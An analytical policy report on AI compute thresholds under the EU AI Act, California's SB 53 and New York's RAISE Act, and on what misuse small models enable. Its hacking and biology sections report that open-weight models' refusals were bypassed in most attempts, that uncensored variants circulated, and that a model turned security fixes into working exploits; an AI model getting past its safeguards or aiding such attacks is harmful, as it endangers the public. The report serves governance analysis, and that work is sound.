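The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which is a legal measure it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three. The Digital Omnibus kept this power, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

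The Commission has considered updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September, lists 10^25 as the threshold in force.

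### The lower European line at 10^23 FLOP

A model can count as general-purpose without being near the frontier. The Act's definition doesn't include a compute threshold, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

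*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, notes that the draft proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it to 10^23 after deciding that several small models among its examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. The Commission says that 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

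A model can be above the 10^23 line while a larger one is below it. The guidelines list the training compute of eight unnamed models, and the only language model below the line has 3.8 billion parameters and matches Microsoft's Phi-3-mini in size and training data. Another model has only 600 million parameters but is above the line because it trained on far more text. The line is only an indicator, so a model below it can still be general-purpose if it is competent at many different tasks, and a model above it can fall outside the definition if it does only one thing, such as transcribing speech.

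Providers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU also have to appoint a representative there. If a model is free and open-source, its provider only has to have the copyright policy and publish the data summary, neither of which requires testing the model for dangerous abilities. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

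To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it without payment, and the provider must publish the parameters together with information about the architecture and use. The provider can still sell optional support. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires such an agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so even the 8-billion-parameter version should not qualify. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence has no such limit.

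Some European rules apply regardless of the underlying model's size or training compute. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the Act has banned AI systems designed to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans other systems that foreseeably produce such images if they lack reasonable safeguards.

### What counts as training compute

The Commission uses two ways of counting compute. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which also includes compute used for other work that improves the model. The table shows how the guidelines treat the main items under the second method.

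| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training of the model itself | Yes |
| Generating synthetic text that stays private, including text the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic text that is publicly available | No |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the new model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
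| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research | No |

The rule on private synthetic text probably pushes few small models past the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen3-32B took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. If a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic part of Qwen3-32B's training text, it would have to write about 22 trillion tokens to bring the total above 10^25. Alibaba generated trillions of tokens, but 22 trillion would be well over half of all the text Qwen3-32B trained on. Even for Microsoft's Phi-4, an extreme case, counting the synthetic text raises the total by only about a quarter. Providers can also avoid counting the compute used to generate synthetic text by making the text public, because the Commission reasons that it may then be impossible to distinguish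 from other public data.

The difference between copying a larger model's parameters and learning from its outputs matters more. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model, so Minitron's cumulative compute includes the 7 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the original. If Nvidia had instead trained a new small model on the larger one's answers, the larger model's training compute would not have counted.

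Compute the provider uses after release also counts, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. A model with 30 billion parameters and 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training could therefore cross the threshold later. At ten operations per parameter for each token, the provider would have to add reinforcement learning on nearly 12 trillion generated tokens, an extraordinary amount for a model of this size.

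Estimates of training compute can be off by up to 30 percent. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers. Inference compute used to serve users does not count, so a model can't cross the threshold by reasoning longer. Ansari makes this point about both the European threshold and a withdrawn American one.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many people fine-tune open-weight models and publish the results. In principle, they become providers of a new model only if their changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

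DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into existing Qwen models shows how high this threshold is. For the 32-billion-parameter student, a third of the original compute is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 800 times the compute needed for one pass through DeepSeek's training samples. Yet the student became a strong reasoning model, which is surely a significant change in capability. DeepSeek therefore seems to have become the provider of a new model under the principle but not under the indicator. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it says is meant mainly for the future.

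If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies: a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The second threshold, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on roughly 185 billion tokens, which is far less than a third of a typical pre-training run. Anyone modifying a small model therefore has a good reason to find out how much compute the original took.

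A modifier who becomes a provider needs to document only the changes and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the stricter duties.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. This definition does not shift as the state of the art advances, although "frontier model" usually means one of the most advanced models at the time.

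The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue alone does not bring a large company's small model under the law, because the model itself must exceed 10^26 operations. To reach that threshold, a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need more than 550 trillion training tokens, about 15 times as many as Qwen3 used.

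SB 53 has no provision that adds a teacher's compute to a student's. It also leaves out most people who modify open-weight models, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or plans to use, the required amount of compute. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, but the governor vetoed it. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

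New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than 5 million dollars. That amount would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's estimate of 7 million dollars for 10^25 FLOP, or about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 2 dollars per hour for an H100 chip. A student of Qwen3-4B's size would be far below either figure, while a dense student with 30 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would be close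 to the threshold. So even this provision would have covered only the largest of the small distilled models.

### Federal rules and South Korea

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American compute threshold. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models were trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari's survey lists no federal threshold that replaced it, but the survey also omits California's law.

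The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025, would have restricted the export of weights for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework.

The federal government has also tried to limit state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, because that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

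South Korea is the other country with a numerical threshold in force. Its AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, and a decree under the act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with other conditions, to decide which AI systems are subject to additional safety duties. As in California, the threshold is far above the training compute of any small model in this comparison.

### Where current models fall

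Developers of recent small models do not always publish how much text they trained on, so the estimates below assume 36 trillion tokens, the published figure for Qwen3. The third column shows how much more text than this a model would have to have used to cross the European threshold. The table includes two older large models because their compute estimates are better known than those of the newest ones.

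| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Main duties in the EU | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 417 trillion | Copyright policy, data summary | No |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 1.2 × 10^24 | 309 trillion | Copyright policy, data summary* | No |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 238 trillion | Copyright policy, data summary* | No |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.8 × 10^24 | 62 trillion | Copyright policy, data summary* | No |
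| Muse Glimmer | 6.5 × 10^24 | 56 trillion | Copyright policy, data summary* | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | already above | All duties, including risk assessment | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 | already above | All duties, including risk assessment | Yes |

*Documentation duties also apply if the licence does not qualify as free and open-source.

All five small models were trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. K2 Horizon 7B would be above 10^23 even if it had trained on only 3 trillion tokens. The estimate for Inkling 2 Mini is probably too low, since it is a looped model, but the true figure would have to be more than eight times the estimate to cross 10^25. Qwen3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer are closer to that threshold, and would cross it with roughly 1.6 times as much training text as Qwen3 had.

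A model with many parameters can also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 is far larger than any of these small models, but it uses few of its parameters for each token, so its training took an estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. By this estimate, it has the same legal status in the EU as the small models trained on its outputs.

### What would change if teachers counted

If providers had to count the compute used to train a teacher model, some small models would cross the threshold, depending on how many teachers they had. The table gives estimates in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

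| Student | Own training | Teachers' training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

Alibaba's two teachers each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, but together they took more. Counting all of that compute toward their students would move even Qwen3-4B into the strict category. DeepSeek's larger student would stay below the threshold because it had only one teacher, R1. Any student of a model above 10^25 FLOP would also exceed the threshold, however small the student was.

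The result also depends on whether the teachers' compute is divided among the students. Dividing it equally among Alibaba's six students would give Qwen3-4B a total of about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

The guidelines exempt the compute used to train a teacher but not the compute used to run it. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so a provider whose student learns from a teacher's probabilities should probably count the compute used to produce them. For a 27-billion-parameter student trained on 36 trillion tokens, a teacher with 32 billion active parameters would add about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it processed every token, bringing the total to 8.1 × 10^24. If the teacher had more than about 58 billion active parameters, the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

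## What harm can be done with models below the thresholds?

Models far below the thresholds can already write scam emails, clone voices, produce fake nude images and argue persuasively about politics, all on cheap hardware. The evidence on hacking and biology is more worrying, but most of it comes from open-weight models that are too large for a home computer. Small models will probably gain similar hacking abilities later, and once their weights are public, no one can monitor or recall them.

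Thresholds leave out small models by design, which is reasonable as long as those models can't do serious damage.

### Fraud, fake images and propaganda

Puri estimated how much computing power an attacker would need to repeat four known kinds of campaign using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters:

- a 2015 fraud in which criminals impersonated employees of the American company Ubiquiti by email and took more than 46 million dollars
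- a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum
- DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, which criminals have used for blackmail
- phone scams in which a cloned voice holds a conversation in real time

Puri divided each campaign into items, such as emails, images or seconds of speech, and measured the compute for each kind of item on Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The speed an attacker needs is then

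speed = (operations for all items) / (time available)

Because the number of items, their length and the size of the model are uncertain, Puri drew these values at random from plausible ranges, repeated the calculation many times and kept the middle 95 percent of the results. Puri then multiplied the upper bounds by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching victims.

Ten V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign, even at the upper bound. In the most demanding case of the Twitter campaign, for example, a model with 30 billion parameters writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^17 operations, less than a millionth of the compute used to train Qwen3-4B.

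The simulation shows only that the hardware is sufficient. Puri acknowledges that it is not yet fully proven that models of this size could carry out the campaigns. The evidence is strongest for images and sound. In studies that Puri cites, people recognised generated faces and voices only about 60 percent of the time, even though very small models had produced them. For text, Puri relies partly on a study in which Claude 3.5 wrote scam emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri adds that several small models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in user ratings, but this is indirect evidence because user ratings don't measure skill at fraud. Still, the language models Puri measured, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023, and small models have improved so much since then that writing convincing messages is unlikely to be the obstacle to such campaigns.

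### Why limits on computing power would not help much

A government could try to stop such campaigns by restricting access to chips instead of regulating models. To test this idea, Puri estimated the compute needed for five ordinary tasks. The table compares these tasks with the Twitter campaign, based on Puri's ranges without the tenfold allowance.

| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
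| Screening a day of email for scams at a firm with 1,000 employees | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Twitter campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |

On these figures, the call centre and the email filter need less compute than the Twitter campaign, so Puri is wrong to write that every ordinary task needs more than every campaign. But a limit strict enough to stop the Twitter campaign would also stop the protein research and the training of the recommendation system, so Puri is still right to conclude that the amount of compute someone uses does not show whether their purpose is harmful.

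Puri also considers the objection that limits on compute would at least keep attackers from running larger campaigns. Such limits would help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. But the Brexit campaign was small by computing standards, and Puri notes that some people think it affected the vote.

### Persuasion

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive, but other methods can make up for size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, and the researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group. Each tenfold increase in training compute moved opinions about 1.6 percentage points further.

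Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a thirteenth of the European threshold. The 405-billion-parameter version took 50 times as much, which should add about 2.7 points on this trend. Hackenburg and colleagues achieved a similar gain with the small model by having it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and having a second model choose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which is at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o without such help.

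However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show that a small model can do this alone. Training the open-weight models directly on the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. An attacker using the same setup would depend on a company that can close the account. Someone could probably build the second model from an open-weight one instead, but the experiment did not test this.

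The models persuaded people mainly by presenting many facts and claims that looked like facts. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but that would be unlikely to deter a propagandist. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so fears about personalised propaganda look exaggerated for now.

Model size matters even less for single persuasive messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages from 24 models on nearly 26,000 people. Frontier models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller, and their advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic. The smallest model tested had only about 70 million parameters, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). Puri cites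 the published version of the experiment as evidence that models with 7 billion parameters can match many larger ones. A propagandist who only needs posts or letters therefore gains little from a frontier model.

These experiments probably overstate what a real campaign could achieve. The participants had agreed to take part and spent an average of nine minutes in conversation, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention. The change in opinion also faded, to about 40 percent of its original size a month after participants talked to GPT-4o.

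### Hacking

Barry estimates that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, based on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) at 157 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) at 162. The leading closed models score 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

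Two government institutes found similar lags for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matches GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI had earlier measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

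Long attacks are harder for these models. AISI also simulated a company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's networks had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, the model often completed the early stages of an attack but did not finish any of the multi-step challenges.

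GLM-5.3, released in August, is clearly dangerous in some situations. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out how to attack the unfixed browser, using about $1,000 of compute for each of six releases.

None of this evidence comes from a small model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and *K2-Horizon* reports 743 billion. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the limit for a small model. Like DeepSeek's R1, GLM-5.3 could still be below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With 36 trillion training tokens, it would stay under that threshold if it used fewer than about 46 billion parameters per token.

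Small models probably need more than a year to catch up with the frontier at hacking. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models of any size are about 4 months behind the frontier, and the small Qwen3.5 model was 11 to 14 months behind, which is 7 to 10 months more. If small models are also 7 to 10 months further behind at hacking, they trail the closed frontier by 13 to 17 months and would match GPT-5.5 between May and September 2027. They may take longer to catch up at carrying out complete attacks, because some small models recover badly from errors.

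Somewhat larger models may reach ordinary users sooner. In August, CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported growing concern among researchers about cheaper, more efficient models. Z.ai has also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of its model. According to *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), it runs on hardware that costs 5,000 to 15,000 dollars. That is two to six times the price of a high-end gaming card, but well within a criminal group's budget.

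### Biology

Less public evidence is available on biology, and much of it concerns whether models refuse to answer, not whether their answers would help anyone make a weapon. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI also tested ability and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. CAISI found that the model did refuse most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, so its refusals seem to depend largely on how the user words the request.

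OpenAI ran the most direct test of what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. The biology training included web browsing, so the model could look up facts it had not learned. According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the retrained models were still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level for biology.

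That was reassuring in 2025 but is weak evidence about current models. Qwen3.5 27B has since matched GPT-5 at medium effort on a broad index, with a fraction of the parameters of the larger gpt-oss model. General science tests don't help much either, because the best models score close to the maximum. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 86 in tests by Artificial Analysis.

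Small models are probably further behind in biology than these scores suggest. Making a biological weapon takes a lot of specialised knowledge, which is where small models are weakest, and search tools only partly fill the gap. An attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, which no language model can provide. These obstacles reduce the risk, but a successful attack could kill so many people that even a small probability matters.

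### How much a small model adds

The danger of a new model depends on how much more harm attackers could do with it than without it, which is called its marginal risk. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit campaign both predate modern language models, so people could do such things without them. A small model would make them cheaper and let one person do the work of many. DeepNude gave people a newer ability, because few could have made convincing fakes themselves, but it was not a language model and its training compute would have been far below any threshold.

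The risks of a small model in hacking and biology should be compared with those of larger open-weight models. Someone who can already download GLM-5.3 or rent a server to run it gains little ability from a weaker model. The small model is cheaper and easier to use in secret, because it runs on a home computer, where no cloud company can notice what the user is doing.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questions how much harm even the largest open-weight models do. Many people had warned of disaster if criminals got a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 reached that level, yet more than a month after Z.ai released its weights there was little public evidence of major new harm. Lambert points out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a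 prepared website. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it.

The lack of visible harm from these models is weak evidence that none is occurring, because investigators rarely disclose which model criminals used, and developers have no records of how their models are used on private computers. Companies that host models can detect misuse and close accounts, as OpenAI did with several used for cyberattacks. Puri expects this to push attackers towards models they can run themselves. Those models are less capable than hosted ones, so attackers would have to give up some capability to avoid possible monitoring.

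An open-weight model's built-in refusals offer little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but their finding fits other evidence. Within about a week of GLM-5.3-Flash's release, jyn found a modified version online whose makers said it refused nothing. AISI also notes that after releasing a model, a developer can no longer monitor it for misuse or withdraw it. Copies people have already downloaded will keep working even if a dangerous ability is discovered later.

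Open-weight models also help defenders. Companies can use them to look for flaws in their own software without sending the code to anyone else, and researchers need access to the weights for some safety work. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge such benefits, as does AISI. For hacking, the lag gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before others have the same ability, and small models take even longer to catch up. A delay is less useful against fraud and propaganda, because they work by deceiving people, which a software update can't fix.

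## Does the progress of small models defeat compute thresholds?

Despite the progress of small models, a compute threshold is still a reasonable way to find the models most likely to be first with a new ability, because those models usually come from the developers with the most compute. But a threshold can't keep an ability rare once it exists, because the compute needed to reproduce it falls too quickly. Much of the dispute over thresholds arises because critics and defenders have different purposes in mind.

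### Is compute a good enough sign of risk?

The best-known criticism is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, part of a company that develops language models. She calls current thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail, because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score of any model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent within two years, and Llama 3 8B easily beat a model with 180 billion parameters. However, these results compare models by size, not training compute. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A small model that beats a large one may have won because it was trained with more compute.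 Hooker gets better support from the studies that measure compute directly, which find that the compute needed for a given score falls several-fold per year.

Hooker also argues that nobody can predict how much compute a particular ability will take, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times the compute threshold that the American executive order set for biological models, yet Hooker sees no clear sign that it is more dangerous than earlier models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight or for obstacles near airports, where good evidence connects the measurement to the harm.

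Heim and Koessler accept that the connection is loose, but they want a threshold only to decide which models get a closer look. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Similarly, EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although the number of users is a weak indicator of how harmful a platform is. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats a threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny.

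This is a good reply as long as the duties are light. Heim and Koessler say that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also distinguishes light duties from heavy ones. A threshold that is too low causes some unnecessary paperwork if the rule only requires developers to register a model. A mistake does much more harm if the rule bans certain uses, so the government then needs better evidence than a FLOP count. The European and Californian duties mostly concern testing, reporting and security, so covering a few harmless models does limited damage.

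The opposite mistake, missing a dangerous model because it is below the threshold, is harder to defend. Such a model never gets a closer look unless an authority such as the European Commission singles it out. Better small models make this mistake more likely.

Some of Hooker's other objections have weakened since 2024. No deployed model exceeded 10^26 operations then, so Hooker could say that the American threshold covered no model in use. Developers have since crossed it, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that fixed thresholds will cover more models each year. Hooker also complained that the rules didn't specify how to count compute across a model's training stages, but the European Commission's guidelines now specify this.

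### Who gets an ability first, and who gets it later

The same improvement in methods helps large and small developers in different ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and about 5 dollars in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance.

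Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company, and an individual. As methods improve, the large company reaches a new ability first, followed by the smaller company and then the individual. By then, the large company has moved on to other abilities.

A short calculation shows why the order stays the same. Suppose that everyone has the same methods and that the compute needed for any given ability falls by a factor of r each year. If the first developer needed C_first operations and a later one can afford only C_later, the later one has to wait

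delay = log(C_first / C_later) / log r

years. A developer with a hundredth of the compute waits 4.2 years if r is 3, and 1.7 years if r is 16. Faster progress shortens the wait, but it never lets the smaller developer go first.

Efficiency gains therefore weaken a threshold meant to contain an ability much more than one meant to give early warning. Containment depends entirely on how long it takes models below the threshold to catch up, while early warning only requires that new abilities appear in the largest training runs, which a threshold easily covers.

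Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant and that all developers share their methods. In practice, frontier developers have increased their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods, both of which extend their lead.

So far, the largest developers have usually reached new capabilities first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The open-weight models that later caused concern fit this pattern. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by several months, and the best open-weight models are still worse at hacking than the best closed ones.

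But o1, the first reasoning model, may have been below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, although it was probably above Europe's. Epoch AI assumes that o1 took only slightly more compute than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and Heim and Koessler wrote that no model had officially reached 10^26 operations by July. Its developer was one of the largest investors in compute, as Pilz and colleagues would predict, but o1 was not necessarily the company's largest training run.

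A smaller developer could also be first if it found a much better method and kept it secret. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, so large differences in method do exist, but in that case a very large company had the advantage. I know of no small general-purpose language model that was first with a dangerous ability.

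Specialised scientific models are a clearer exception. When researchers had a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of the protein model AlphaFold at about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-3's. Biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold is practical for them because it would cover too many developers. Critics and defenders of compute thresholds largely agree on this point, and the progress of small language models hardly affects it.

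### Compute that a training total misses

Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, gives three reasons why training compute has become a worse measure of ability:

- some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others
- developers use a lot of compute on work that the usual totals leave out, such as training a teacher model
- what a model can do in practice also depends on the tools and inference compute it gets

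o1 is again the main example of uneven returns. A small amount of reasoning training, together with longer answers, raised the score on difficult mathematics problems from 50 percent for GPT-4o to 95 percent for o1. Simply adding up operations therefore gives too little weight to the ones that raised the score.

Epoch AI warned that developers could use a fraction of the threshold's compute to build a model far better than those the threshold was meant to cover. This had already happened. A 2023 version of GPT-4, trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 31 percent on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent with about a sixth of that compute. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 49 percent with roughly a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute. Within two years, therefore, the European threshold failed to cover all models that could match GPT-4's score on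 hard science questions.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler wrote that post-training was unlikely to let models skip several generations of larger training runs, and recommended counting only pre-training compute. Small models have since made roughly that jump relative to older models. But their main point was about how models rank against others trained with far more compute, and on this they were mostly right, because developers used the same methods to improve large models too. In competition mathematics, for example, the 7-billion-parameter student was far ahead of GPT-4o but well behind its teacher.

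The imbalance between kinds of training may also become less important for frontier models. When Epoch AI wrote about it in 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold per year. At those rates, reasoning training would overtake pre-training within about half a year if it began at a tenth of pre-training compute. After that, it can't grow much faster than a developer's whole budget. Because the European and Californian totals both include reinforcement learning, they would again rise roughly in line with frontier developers' spending. This correction doesn't apply to small models, because distillation lets their developers skip most of the compute-intensive training.

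Distillation can greatly reduce the student's training compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. The usual compute totals also leave out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

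Tools and inference compute can improve a model after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that far more compute per answer could raise a model below a threshold to the level of models above it. A rule that counted this compute would depend on how people use a model, which a developer can't know in advance. However, the paper also notes that someone who gave 100,000 times the usual inference compute to a model like GPT-4 might be unable to use most of it without a lot of further research.

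How much this helps a person with one computer depends on how long they can wait. Suppose a small reasoning model normally writes 9,000 tokens per answer and, optimistically, that a hundred times as much reasoning makes up for a hundred times less training compute. Each answer would then need 900,000 tokens, which would take five hours at 50 tokens per second. That is far too slow for a chatbot, but it might be acceptable to an attacker looking for a flaw in one valuable target.

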